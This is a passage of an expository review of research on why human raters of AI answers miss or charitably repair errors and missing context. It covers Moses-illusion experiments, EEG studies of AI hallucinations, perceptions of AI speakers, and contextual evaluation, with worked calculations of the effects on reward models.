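The table gives results from other experiments in which people knew to watch for errors. Most come from the research survey in Büttner's *Moses and the Ark* (2002). The others come from *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) and *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020).

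| Task | Errors missed | Did the researchers check that people knew the facts? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge statements true or false | 27% | Yes | Büttner |
| Underline false information in short passages | 20–31% | Yes | Büttner |
| Decide whether a question is accurately phrased, balancing speed and accuracy | 33% | Yes | Büttner |
| The same, with accuracy stressed | 18% | Yes | Büttner |
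| Report faulty questions without answering any | 38% | Yes | Kamas and colleagues |
| Answer questions with the suspect word in capitals | 25% | In one of two experiments | Kamas and colleagues |
| Choose from four options, one of them "can't say" | 49% | Only in a separate group | Speckmann and Unkelbach |

The 49% is probably too high. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested 120 other people from the same student population and found that they knew only about 70% of the underlying facts, so some of the 98 participants must have missed errors because they didn't know the facts. In later experiments, Speckmann and Unkelbach paid people for right answers and took money away for wrong ones, which reduced the illusion only slightly.

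Erickson and Mattson warned everyone, so their experiment cannot show how much a warning helps. A warning might change people's sensitivity, which is their ability to tell faulty questions from sound ones, or their bias, which is their readiness to call any question faulty. Kamas and colleagues measured the two separately. People who only had to report faults flagged 62% of the faulty questions and 11% of the sound ones, while people who also had to answer the sound questions flagged 40% and 5%. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the first group's sensitivity was 0.83 and the second's was 0.79, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the apparent improvement came from a greater readiness to call any question faulty. The same could be true of the drop from 33% to 18% when experimenters stressed accuracy.

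Two other changes did raise sensitivity. Putting the suspect word in capitals helped a little, though it also made people more suspicious of sound questions. First asking about something that sets Moses apart from Noah, such as "What sea did Moses part?", worked better, reducing misses from 42% to 30% with no reliable change in bias. Drawing attention to the difference between the wrong word and the right one seems to help more than general vigilance.

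In Baker and Wagner's underlining experiment, people also caught fewer errors in subordinate clauses (69%) than in main clauses (80%). One sentence mentioned in passing that doctors let blood with the aid of rats, where it should have said leeches. A long AI answer has many places where a false detail like this could appear.

### Correcting the word or barely checking it

Readers who answer a question about Moses's ark as if it said "Noah" may be unconsciously registering the error and answering the question the writer evidently meant. Or they may never check the name closely. Kamas and colleagues favour this second explanation, which they call partial matching. Readers compare a question with what they remember and accept a word that shares enough features with the expected one. Moses and Noah, for example, are both bearded old men in biblical stories about water. The illusion disappeared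 when Erickson and Mattson used Nixon instead, but that result fits both explanations, because a writer is also far more likely to confuse Noah with Moses than with Nixon.

Simple politeness can be ruled out with more confidence. Reder and Kusbit told some people to report the faults and others to overlook them and answer anyway. People were faster and more accurate at overlooking the faults, but reporting them should have been easier if people had noticed them and were being tactful. Speckmann and Unkelbach add that "can't say" was on the screen for every question, so rejecting a question was cooperative. Neither result counts against the idea that readers correct faults without noticing.

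Kamas and colleagues report an experiment in which people first read questions and later had to supply the underlying facts, such as who took the animals on the Ark. People gave the wrong name 13.8% of the time if they had read the faulty version of the question, and 3.3% of the time if they had read a version that named nobody. Those who read the faulty version had absorbed some of the error. If they had corrected "Moses" to "Noah" as they read, they should have remembered Noah more easily.

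Reder and Kusbit found that people spent, if anything, longer on the wrong word when they missed the error than when they caught it. They had certainly read the word, and could have used the extra time to correct it. The memory results still make partial matching look like the better explanation of the Moses illusion, but it cannot explain the candle sentence, from which readers take a specific meaning that the words do not have. The answer "two" is much weaker evidence of what a reader understood, because it is the same whether the reader took "Moses" to mean "Noah" or hardly considered the name.

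Raters need different remedies for the two mistakes. A pharmacist who remembers the insulin answer as saying "fridge" has repaired it and needs to reread the text, while one who remembers "freezer" has missed an error and needs to think about what the word means.

Knowledge may also protect the pharmacist more than the earlier calculation implied. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) asked whether experts still miss such errors in their own subjects. Speckmann and Unkelbach summarise the result as a weaker illusion among experts. The patient, who has no correct fact to compare with the answer, believes it.

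### Brain responses to hallucinations

Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, looked for signs of these processes in the brain. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 27 people checking AI-written descriptions of pictures. Each participant saw a picture for six seconds, then a sentence one word at a time, and then pressed a key to say whether the two matched. The sentences came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model from 2025. Half of the 120 sentences were accurate, and half contained a hallucination, such as an object that was not in the picture or the wrong number of objects. On average, participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly.

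Zhu and colleagues compared brain responses to accurate words, hallucinated words that the participant caught, and hallucinated words that the participant missed. Caught errors produced stronger responses than accurate words in every period they examined, from about a tenth of a second after the word appeared, when the signal reflects attention, to about six tenths, when it reflects reanalysis and repair. Missed errors showed no significant difference from accurate words in any period or any region of the scalp. The researchers also trained programs to distinguish errors from accurate words using the recordings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the programs scored 0.80 to 0.94 for caught errors and 0.49 to 0.53 for missed errors.

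The late signal associated with repair did not appear when readers missed errors, which is weak evidence that they were checking shallowly rather than silently correcting the words. Each participant missed only about seven errors, judging by the accuracy rates for the different kinds of hallucination, and the experiment could reliably detect only medium or large differences. Zhu and colleagues suggest that readers may still register a conflict in meaning unconsciously, because the signal at about four tenths of a second did not differ significantly between caught and missed errors. But that signal did not differ significantly between missed errors and accurate words either, so the question remains open.

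The task also gave people little to repair. A sentence that mentions three dogs instead of two still makes sense, and a participant might accept it after forgetting how many dogs were in the picture. Zhu and colleagues think that fluent AI writing fails to prompt readers to check facts. Their experiment didn't vary fluency, although Speckmann and Unkelbach cite earlier work in which harder-to-process text weakened the Moses illusion. The experiment also didn't include descriptions written by people, and Zhu and colleagues don't report telling participants that an AI had written the sentences. The results therefore can't show that people process an AI's errors differently from a person's.

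### When the reader's job is to find errors

Unlike ordinary readers, raters are asked to look for faults, but this does not ensure that they find them. Participants in the Moses studies were also asked to look for errors, and they still missed between about a fifth and a half of them. Being asked to look helps more with garbled wording, which Ryskin and colleagues' participants nearly always changed, but current models rarely produce it. The greater danger for raters is a plausible wrong word in a well-formed sentence.

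Telling raters to be more critical may mainly make them more suspicious, as in Kamas and colleagues' experiment. If so, they will mark down sound answers along with faulty ones. Average scores would look less inflated, but marking two answers down equally doesn't change which one a rater prefers.

The exact miss rates probably do not apply to raters. Experimenters chose the errors because they were easy to miss, and the participants could not look anything up. Raters can often reread an answer and check it, though they may have to read several hundred words instead of one sentence. Participants did not score what they read in any of these experiments, so the effect on ratings has to be calculated. Suppose two answers about insulin are equally good except that one mistakenly uses the word "freezer", which should lower its reward by two points. A rater who sees the error should prefer the correct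 answer 88% of the time. If raters miss the error a quarter of the time and choose at random when they do, they will prefer the correct answer only 79% of the time. The reward model would then learn a gap of 1.3 points instead of 2.

Comparing two answers might also reduce the problem. A rater who reads "fridge" in one answer and "freezer" in the other can see the difference between the right and wrong words, much as the question about the sea reminded people how Moses differs from Noah. This would work only if the answers disagree, because two answers that both say "freezer" give the rater no hint that anything is wrong.

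## Whether readers are as charitable to text they believe an AI wrote

Garfinkel's students thought that a person was advising them, and Ryskin and colleagues' participants thought they were correcting transcripts of a person's speech. Raters usually know that a language model wrote the answer. If people repair a text less when they believe a machine wrote it, experiments on human talk will overstate how much raters repair. Researchers have tested this by keeping the words the same and changing only the supposed author. They mostly find that people read less into words they believe an AI wrote, but still read something into them.

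### A guessing game with ChatGPT

Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, asked 40 native English speakers to interpret short messages that ChatGPT had supposedly written. In one trial, the screen showed a red square, a red circle and a third object that was neither red nor a circle, and the message was "red". Participants knew that the sender could send only "red", "green", "circle" or "triangle", so it could not send "square".

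Taken literally, "red" fits the square and the circle equally well. But a sender who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else on the screen, so choosing "red" implies the square. Participants divided 100 points among the three objects by how likely ChatGPT was to mean each one. Someone who reads the message literally gives the square about 50 points, while someone certain that "red" implies the square gives it 100.

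Over the eight trials of this kind, the implied object got an average of 60.4 points with ChatGPT as the sender. In an earlier study by Mayn and Demberg that used the same game, it got 70.8 points when the sender was supposedly another adult and 56.8 when it was supposedly a four-year-old. A literal reading would give the object 50 points, so the implicature added 10.4 points with ChatGPT as the sender, half the 20.8 it added with an adult. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but participants were not randomly assigned to ChatGPT or the adult, so differences between the two groups could account for some of it.

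After the game, Mayn and colleagues explained the reasoning that a good sender needs and asked participants how likely ChatGPT was to be capable of it. The average rating was 4.05 out of 5, but most of the people who rated it 5 had interpreted its messages more or less literally during the game. Some of them probably hadn't seen the inference themselves until the researchers explained it. Mayn and colleagues also suggest that people can believe ChatGPT is able to pick the most helpful word without expecting it to do so. Grice's inference requires that expectation, because the listener has to assume that the speaker is trying to help.

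People may also try harder to work out what another human meant than what a computer meant. Mayn and colleagues cite an experiment by Peña and others in which people considered a computer partner's point of view less than a person's. The difference disappeared when the researchers presented the computer as a collaborator with a shared goal. A chatbot that answers a user's question looks much more like a collaborator than the sender in the guessing game did, so the game may understate how charitable people are to chatbots.

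The game is also hard. Even with an adult sender, 16 of 40 people said they had guessed between the two red objects. Almost everyone infers without effort that a "popular" train must arrive in time, and people are more likely to keep making such easy inferences when they stop trying. If the halving did apply to the train reply, the inferred arrival time would add half a point of reward instead of one. A rater would then prefer that reply to the empty one 62% of the time, compared with 73% under full charity and 50% under none.

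### Irony or misunderstanding

When a remark makes no sense if taken literally, a reader can look for a hidden point or decide that the speaker made a mistake. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) tested whether this choice depends on whether readers believe a person or an AI wrote the remark. The researchers told 30 native Mandarin speakers that a person had written the replies in a set of short dialogues, and told 29 others that an AI companion had. In one dialogue, a person says, "I ate fried chicken all day today," and gets the reply, "You ate so healthily!" Each participant read 40 replies that clashed with what came before, and later classified them as irony, misunderstanding, politeness or something else.

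| Supposed author | Called irony | Called misunderstanding | Called politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 842 (70%) | 177 (15%) | 102 (9%) |
| AI companion | 634 (55%) | 455 (39%) | 40 (3%) |

The percentages are shares of all the clashing replies that each group saw. Irony was still the most common reading under the AI label, but people were far more willing to believe that the AI had missed the point. This fits an observation from earlier research cited in *Cooperation in Online Conversations* (Jacquet, Baratgin and Jamet, 2019). When a person says something irrelevant, listeners tend to conclude that they want to change the subject, but when a machine does, listeners usually conclude that it has not understood. A rater who thinks this way might read "The 7:15 is a popular choice" as a failure to understand the question, and so not infer the arrival time.

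Rao and colleagues wrote the dialogues themselves and admit that some lines may have sounded unnatural. Participants might have felt free to call an odd line a mistake when it was attributed to an AI but too polite to do so when it was attributed to a person, which would explain part of the gap.

They also recorded electrical activity from the scalp as people read the key word. Starting about half a second after the word, irony raised a late signal by 0.62 microvolts under the human label and 0.35 under the AI label. An early signal, at about 0.2 seconds, showed a similar gap. Rao and colleagues interpret the weaker late signal under the AI label as less effort to find an intended meaning. But within the AI group, people who trusted AI more also had a weaker late signal, which the researchers interpret as trust making the irony easier to understand. The sorting task is better evidence, because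 a weaker signal can't easily support both interpretations without independent evidence of which is right. The analysis also counted 62 electrodes as separate observations, although neighbouring electrodes pick up much the same activity, and this can make a small difference look more certain than it is.

The irony experiment did not include ratings of the replies. In the same team's study of puns, the AI label again changed brain responses, but participants rated the jokes about equally funny under either label. People may therefore read text differently when they believe an AI wrote it, but still give it the same score.

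### Distrust can increase repair

Doubts about a speaker reduce some kinds of repair but not others. A reader who thinks the speaker is careless has less reason to infer an implicature, because that inference assumes the speaker chose these words for a reason. The same reader has more reason to correct a garbled sentence, because a careless speaker is more likely to have chosen the wrong words.

Listeners are more likely to correct an implausible sentence, such as the candle sentence, when the speaker has a foreign accent. Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Don’t Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, found this in three experiments with native English speakers, and repeated each one. The accent made no difference when a sentence needed two changes to make sense, so listeners were making extra allowance only for small slips.

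Wu and Cai describe an eye-tracking experiment by Grodner and Sedivy that shows how an implicature can be lost. People told to "pick up the tall cup" normally assume that "tall" distinguishes it from a short one, and they look at the tall cup sooner if a short cup is also in view. Listeners showed no sign of this inference when they had been told that the speaker had an impairment affecting language and social skills and also heard the speaker call objects by the wrong names.

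Readers can also rate a sentence higher when they don't draw an implicature from it. In *Sins of omission are more likely to be forgiven in non-native speakers* (2018), Fairchild and Papafragou gave native English speakers a short biography of a writer and asked them to rate how much sense that person's written sentences made. One was "Some people have noses with two nostrils," which is true but suggests that other people's noses are different. Readers rated such sentences higher when the biography described a non-native speaker. In a further experiment, the biographies described two writers who had both moved from China, and readers were lenient only towards the one whose biography mentioned a strong accent.

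A reader who doubts that the writer deliberately chose "some" over "all" in a sentence such as "Some people have noses" has no reason to infer that other people lack them, and is left with a true sentence. Or the reader may notice the odd suggestion and forgive it. *Pragmatics and social meaning* (2020) provides some evidence for forgiveness. Fairchild, Mathis and Papafragou asked participants why a person who had looked in a refrigerator mentioned the bananas and apples but not the pears. Participants blamed inability, rather than unwillingness, about twice as often when the person was a non-native speaker. This kind of forgiveness isn't repair, because the reader knows what the sentence left out.

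This matters when an answer is dangerous because of what it implies. Suppose a user photographs some mushrooms, all of them poisonous, and a model replies that some of them are poisonous. The user may infer that the others are safe to eat. A rater who doesn't expect a model to choose its words carefully will miss that implication, see a true sentence, and rate it too generously. Distrust would lower the rating of the train reply but raise the rating of this one, so telling raters to assume less of a model would not reliably reduce inflation.

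### Beliefs about identity, fidelity and knowledge

Wu and Cai try to explain such patterns with a model in which readers hold three beliefs about whoever they are communicating with. Identity covers traits such as age and dialect, and determines what such a person usually means and how they word it. For example, "bonnet" suggests an engine cover from a British speaker and a hat from an American one. Fidelity, written Φ, is the probability that the speaker's words match the message; otherwise, the words could be anything. Knowledge, written Λ, is the probability that the message is one a well-informed speaker would mean; otherwise, the message could be anything. In the noisy-channel formula, fidelity affects the probability of the words given the message, and knowledge affects the prior.

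Wu and Cai argue that speakers can seem poor in different ways. Adults using a second language seem low in fidelity but normal in knowledge, and young children seem low in both. Language models seem high in fidelity but low in knowledge, because people expect their sentences to be flawless but distrust their facts.

The insulin answer shows what this does to repair. Suppose the pharmacist reads "Keep it in the freezer", considers just two possible messages, fridge and freezer, and assumes that any well-informed writer means the fridge. Take a nurse writing in a second language, with Φ at 0.8 and Λ at 0.98. When the words are random, half of them will be "freezer", so a nurse who means the fridge writes "freezer" with probability 0.2 × ½ = 0.1. A nurse who means the freezer writes it with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. The priors are 0.99 for the fridge and 0.01 for the freezer. Then

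fridge: 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099

freezer: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009

and the pharmacist should be 92% sure that the nurse meant the fridge. The same sum for other writers, again with invented values, gives very different results.

| Writer | Fidelity Φ | Knowledge Λ | Probability that "freezer" meant the fridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse writing in a second language | 0.8 | 0.98 | 92% |
| Model whose facts the pharmacist distrusts | 0.98 | 0.6 | 4% |
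| Model the pharmacist thinks as well informed as the nurse | 0.98 | 0.98 | 50% |
| Model the pharmacist thinks almost never wrong | 0.98 | 0.998 | 91% |

A pharmacist who distrusts the model reads "freezer" literally and marks the answer wrong, while one who thinks the model almost never makes factual mistakes corrects the word and may give full marks. On this account, a better reputation for accuracy makes raters more likely to repair the errors that remain. Wu and Cai make a related prediction about brain responses, which are weaker when an absurd statement comes from an AI than when it comes from a person. They expect this gap to shrink as the AI's reputation improves, and to reverse if people come to think it knows more than an adult does. They acknowledge that the values they use for each kind of speaker are assumptions.

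Wu and Cai's evidence for the low-knowledge profile comes mainly from an EEG experiment they ran with Rao before the one on irony. People read sentences attributed to either a language model or a person. When the sentence was attributed to a language model, a nonsensical word drew a weaker brain response at about 0.4 seconds, which is linked to difficulty with meaning. A grammatical error drew a stronger late response, which is linked to reanalysis. Wu and Cai conclude that readers were prepared for nonsense from a language model but surprised by bad grammar.

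That is plausible, but it does not settle how raters would do. A weak response to nonsense could come from a reader who expects errors. It could also come from one who is paying too little attention to catch them, like the people in Zhu and colleagues' experiment whose brains barely reacted to the hallucinations they missed. The senseless words also drew a stronger late response under the AI label, which suggests that readers eventually put effort into processing them.

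The guessing game is a bigger problem for Wu and Cai's account. Finding the red square takes no knowledge of the world, only a sender whose words reliably reflect a careful choice, and on this account people think language models are such senders. Participants should then have inferred at least as much from ChatGPT's messages as from an adult's, but they inferred half as much. Low fidelity does not easily explain this, because participants rated ChatGPT's ability highly. The three beliefs seem to leave out a fourth, whether the speaker is trying to be understood.

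### How people rated Alexa

Unlike these experiments, *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (Panfili, Duman and colleagues, 2021) asked people to score a real system's answers. In 2019, the researchers, who worked for Amazon, watched 23 people use the company's voice assistant, Alexa, in an Amazon lab. The participants all had an Alexa device at home, and they rated Alexa's replies from one to five. The researchers then picked out the replies that seemed to break one of Grice's maxims.

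| Maxim broken | Number of replies | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (false or unsupported) | 7 | 4.71 |
| Quantity (too little or too much) | 135 | 4.15 |
| Manner (unclear, too fast, clumsy) | 109 | 3.56 |
| Relation (irrelevant) | 471 | 2.86 |

The false answers got the highest ratings. One participant asked for the highest point in the Seattle area, and Alexa replied that the highest point in Seattle is Mount Rainier, which is about three hours' drive from the city. The participant rated this answer a five. They may have read "Seattle" as "the Seattle area" and so repaired the answer to fit their question, arguably fairly.

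Another participant asked about the weather in Mordor without knowing that it is a fictional place in *The Lord of the Rings*. Alexa misheard and gave the forecast for Vidor, Texas. The participant wondered whether Mordor was in Texas, decided that Alexa must be right, and gave it a five. Garfinkel's students had also changed their view of the situation so that an answer would still make sense. Like his students, some Alexa users blamed their own phrasing. After several failed attempts to find out who held a baseball team's home run record, one woman concluded that the statistic might not exist.

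These people trusted a machine's facts much more than Wu and Cai's profile of a language model would suggest. Panfili and colleagues think this is because the participants saw Alexa as a window onto the internet. If so, how much people think a machine knows depends on how they think it gets its answers, and a chatbot that shows its web searches might earn the same trust.

The participants rated irrelevant replies much lower. In Grice's account, a listener looks for an implicature when a remark seems irrelevant, as with the remark about the supermarket. When someone asked which language people speak in Monte Carlo and was told about a place in Portugal, there was nothing sensible to infer, and participants rated the reply a two. But the train reply names a train, so it sounds as if it answers the question. The low ratings for irrelevant replies therefore don't show that raters would mark it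 down.

Seven false answers are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Panfili and colleagues had no human assistant for comparison. A researcher sat in the room and discussed the ratings, and one participant refused to give anything below a three. Some of the generosity may have been politeness. In an older experiment that Rao and colleagues describe, people judged a computer's performance more favourably when they gave their opinion on that same computer than when they used a different computer or a paper questionnaire.

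### What experience with a model teaches

*Speaker effects in language comprehension* (Wu and Cai, 2026) argues that listeners start with broad beliefs about a speaker's group and refine them as they hear more from that speaker. A new rater may start with a general idea of what AI is like and have a detailed idea of one model after a few hundred answers.

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can learn to read less into one particular speaker's words. In a block-building game, people followed written instructions from two characters, Pia and Lisa, who both sometimes left out a colour or a number, as in "stack two blocks". Builders assumed that a missing colour was the one they had just used, which was always right for Pia but wrong for Lisa in eight cases out of twelve. Over only 20 instructions from each character, builders became less confident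 about filling Lisa's gaps. They stayed confident when her instructions were complete, so they had not simply stopped trusting her.

The builders learned this because they saw the intended structure after every attempt. A rater who assumes an arrival time for the 7:15 train and moves on to the next comparison never finds out that it gets in at 9:20. Without that feedback, experience could just as easily strengthen the habit of filling in what an answer leaves out, because each repaired answer looks like another good one and raises the rater's opinion of the model.

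Bila and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, on the game. The models filled Pia's gaps in the expected way 89% to 98% of the time, and their stated confidence was lower for Lisa's incomplete instructions. In a second version, the models could ask a question for a small penalty, but they did not use their confidence to decide when asking was worthwhile. If autoraters behave similarly, their stated doubts about an answer's author may have little effect on their scores.

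### Raters compared with these participants

Raters know they are reading an AI's words, as the participants in these experiments did, but their experience with AI differs. Mayn and colleagues' participants rated their experience with ChatGPT at about two on a five-point scale, and they were thinking of GPT-3.5. Professional raters know current models well and may think the models are much more knowledgeable. By the calculation for the pharmacist, that would make these raters quicker to correct a wrong word.

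Raters also do a different task from the participants in these studies. Mayn and colleagues asked what the sender meant, and Rao and colleagues asked whether a remark was ironic or mistaken. Both questions direct attention to the author, whereas a rater can judge how good an answer is without thinking about who wrote it. Wu and Cai's model includes a weight for how much a reader takes the particular speaker into account. When the weight is zero, the reader relies on general expectations, which Wu and Cai set to those for a competent adult. They also suggest that using beliefs about a speaker takes mental effort, though they base this on a single finding about working memory. If they are right, a tired rater with a long queue would read a model's answer much as they would a person's, and would show little of the reduced charity seen in the guessing game.

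The cancelling clause could be used to test whether raters read less into a model's words. Raters would score the train reply with and without "but I don't know when it gets in". Half of them would believe that a member of the station staff wrote it, and the other half that an AI did. If raters do read less into a model's words, the clause should lower the score less when they believe an AI wrote the reply. Any penalty for admitting ignorance would not affect the comparison, as long as raters applied it about equally to people and models.

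## What raters assume when they are not shown the context

Besides working out what an author meant, a rater has to work out what the user wanted, often from very little information. Researchers commonly show raters one question and one answer, without the earlier conversation or any description of the user. In an invented example, a user asks, "Which train gets me there before nine?" and the model replies, "The 7:15 gets in at 8:40." The reply states an arrival time, but a rater who sees only these two messages doesn't know where the user is going. A rater who assumes that the train goes to the right city has repaired the question by filling in a destination that makes the answer fit.

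### Film recommendations without the conversation

In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested how seeing less of a conversation affects raters. They picked one reply from each of 40 conversations in ReDial, a collection in which one person asks another for film recommendations. Some raters saw only the reply and the user message just before it. Others also saw the previous three messages, or the previous seven, which the researchers treated as the full conversation.

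In the experiment, 78 crowd workers judged the replies, with three workers per reply in each condition. They judged relevance by deciding whether the film matched the user's request. They scored usefulness on a three-point scale, and for this they also saw the user's response to the reply.

Raters who saw none of the earlier conversation judged more replies relevant and more replies useful than raters in any other condition, although the replies were the same. Their relevance labels matched those from the full-conversation condition for 61% of the replies, but their usefulness labels matched for only 15%. Random usefulness scores would have matched about a third of the time, so the context seems to have shifted the scores in a consistent direction.

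Siro and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 if raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. For relevance, κ rose from 0.53 with no context to 0.61 with three messages and 0.70 with the full conversation. The researchers treat higher agreement as a sign of better labels. That may be right, but some of the rise could come from the way κ works. The formula is

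κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is how often two raters agree and P_e is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two raters agree on 85% of replies. If each calls 80% of the replies relevant, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and κ is 0.17 / 0.32, or 0.53. If each calls only half of them relevant, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.70. With these invented shares, κ rises by exactly as much as it did in the experiment, although the raters agree no more often than before. They have only become less generous.

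Raters' agreement on usefulness rose from 0.64 with no context to 0.68 with three messages, then fell to 0.56 with the full conversation. Siro and colleagues think the full conversation sometimes gave raters conflicting evidence. For example, if a reply repeated a film the user had already mentioned, and the user then said they would watch it, some raters would mark the reply down for repetition and others would credit it for pleasing the user.

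### An assumed request or the benefit of the doubt

Siro and colleagues suggest that raters without context assumed an earlier request that the reply would fit. They also suggest that these raters gave the reply the benefit of the doubt because they had no evidence against it. Only the first explanation involves repair. Suppose the visible message is "Anything similar?" and the reply recommends *The Notebook*. Two raters could both label the reply "relevant" for different reasons. One assumes the user asked for a love story. The other has no idea what the user asked for, but has to choose between "relevant" and "not relevant", and "not relevant" seems unfair.

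The experiment can't distinguish between these two kinds of rater. The actual raters can't have approved every reply, because κ would then have been close to zero, but they could have judged the replies they had enough information about and approved the rest without judging them. The researchers noticed the effect most when the user's message was casual, such as a question about a film mentioned earlier, which both explanations predict.

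Two changes to the rating task would help distinguish raters who are unsure what the user asked from raters who repair the answer by assuming a request that fits it. Raters could have a "can't tell" option, which only the unsure raters would use, and they could write down what they thought the user had asked for. If the option removed most of the extra approval, few raters were repairing answers. If many raters confidently described a request they had never seen, repair would be the better explanation. The distinction matters in practice because a "can't tell" button is easy to add but doesn't help with raters who don't realise that anything is missing.

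The usefulness ratings may have a simpler cause. Raters could see the user's reaction, and a user who says "I'll watch it" gives them a good reason to approve. A rater who cannot see that the film came up earlier misses the fault because the evidence is hidden, not because they invented anything.

People wrote the recommendations, though Siro and colleagues asked raters to imagine they were evaluating a dialogue system. The experiment therefore shows how people judge text they think of as a system's, but not how much credit they would give a real system's mistakes. A person who has followed a conversation will usually recommend something suitable, so raters who assumed that the recommendation fit the request were probably often right. They would be wrong more often about a chatbot that lost track of the conversation. The researchers also had no ratings from the people who had asked for the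 films, so nobody knows which condition's ratings came closest to those users' own opinions.

### Replacing the conversation with something shorter

Reading whole conversations takes time, so Siro and colleagues tried giving raters a substitute alongside the latest exchange. GPT-4 wrote either a summary of the conversation or one sentence about what the user wanted. In a third version, a simple program looked for phrases such as "looking for" and copied the user's first request.

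| What raters saw besides the latest exchange | κ for relevance | κ for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4's sentence about what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4's summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| The user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| The previous three messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| The full conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The summaries improved agreement on relevance slightly and barely changed agreement on usefulness. Raters complained that the summaries left out the user's feelings. Before the experiment, the researchers had regenerated 15 summaries that mentioned too few of the films. If a summary omits a film the user has already seen, the rater still doesn't know the user has seen it, but may be more confident.

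The user's own request, only a line or two long, worked best, partly because people in ReDial rarely change their minds about what they want. If a conversation moved from love stories to horror films, the first request would mislead every rater in the same way, and they might agree perfectly on the wrong label. Siro and colleagues suspect that some of the agreement in their experiment arose this way, because the usefulness labels from raters who saw the first request were less consistent with those from the other conditions.

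### Questions that leave out what the answer depends on

Sometimes there is no earlier conversation to show. A user with high blood pressure might ask, "Is coffee good for you?" without mentioning the condition. This is an underspecified query, one that leaves out context a good answer depends on. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied how common such queries are and how raters handle them in *Contextualized Evaluations*.

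Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 3,580 queries from five collections used to compare language models, including Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval. It labelled 76% of them open-ended, 19% subjective, 18% incomplete and 2% ambiguous, with some queries given several labels. The 76% overstates how often context is missing, because a question can have many good answers without depending on anything about the user. The researchers also had three language models judge whether each query needed more context, and all three marked 1,881 queries (53%) as needing it. Even on the strictest reading, which counts only incomplete queries, nearly one in five is underspecified.

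Missing context can also lower marks. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, studied factual questions that researchers mark against an answer key. The question in their title doesn't specify the championship, the year or what counts as rich. Their classifier, which was right about three-quarters of the time, classified 16% of the questions in one benchmark and 53% in another as underspecified. Models scored worse on these questions. When a language model rewrote them to supply the missing details, GPT-4o's score on one benchmark rose from 35% to 57%. The rewriting model had access to the correct answers, so the paper treats this improvement as an upper limit. Still, a model that chooses a reasonable reading loses marks if the key is based on a different one, whereas a human rater without a key can decide that the user meant whatever the model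 answered.

### Separating the raters' context from the model's

For each query, Malaviya and colleagues had language models write up to ten follow-up questions and choose an answer to each. For the coffee query, one might be "Do you have hypertension?" with the answer "Yes." People who checked a sample thought that 76% of the follow-up questions were important and 90% of the sets of possible answers were realistic. The researchers then compared pairs of models in three settings:

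1. Neither the models nor the raters saw the follow-up answers.
2. Only the raters saw them, so the models' responses were the same as before.
3. Both saw them, so the models could adapt their responses to the user.

The change in results from setting 1 to setting 2 comes from the effect on raters, and the change from setting 2 to setting 3 comes from the new responses. Human raters judged 100 queries for three pairs of models in each setting, with three raters per comparison, for a total of 2,700 ratings. Autoraters judged all 1,881 queries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the first-named model, won by the second, and tied, based on majority votes.

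| Pair | Who saw the context | Human raters | Autoraters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Nobody | 40 / 49 / 11 | 39 / 53 / 8 |
| | Raters only | 41 / 51 / 9 | 54 / 46 / under 1 |
| | Raters and models | 53 / 33 / 14 | 68 / 32 / under 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Nobody | 59 / 38 / 4 | 47 / 47 / 6 |
| | Raters only | 46 / 36 / 18 | 45 / 55 / under 1 |
| | Raters and models | 56 / 24 / 20 | 75 / 24 / under 1 |
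| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | Nobody | 39 / 54 / 7 | 55 / 39 / 6 |
| | Raters only | 37 / 50 / 13 | 47 / 53 / under 1 |
| | Raters and models | 49 / 34 / 16 | 64 / 36 / under 1 |

The most quoted result is that context reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Gemini. In a blog post about the work, Malaviya and colleagues wrote that "one model beat another in the standard, context-agnostic setting" but "became the decisive winner" when both models adapted to the context. As written, the same model won both times, so there was no reversal. Most readers will repair the sentence by inferring that the model lost the first time.

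That reversal compares setting 1 with setting 3, so it combines the effect of context on raters with its effect on responses. When only the raters saw the context, GPT-4o's share of human votes went from 40.2% to 40.9%. It overtook Gemini only after both models had rewritten their responses. Among human raters, the reversal therefore shows that GPT-4o was better at adapting to a user, not that raters had been giving Gemini undeserved credit.

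The result for Claude and Llama is more relevant to repair. With the responses unchanged, Claude's share fell from 58.8% to 45.9% when raters learned about the user, while Llama's barely changed and ties rose from 3.8% to 17.6%. Leaving out ties, the preference formula that reward models use would put Claude ahead by 0.45 points in setting 1 and 0.23 in setting 2. Raters may have imagined a user whom Claude's response suited, then stopped giving it credit for that fit when they learned it didn't suit the actual user.

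The evidence for this is weak. The percentages correspond to Claude winning 47 of 80 comparisons without context and 39 of 85 with it. A simple test suggests that chance would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. The rise in ties, from 3 to 15, is much less likely to be chance. But tied responses could be equally good or equally bad, and the published percentages don't show which.

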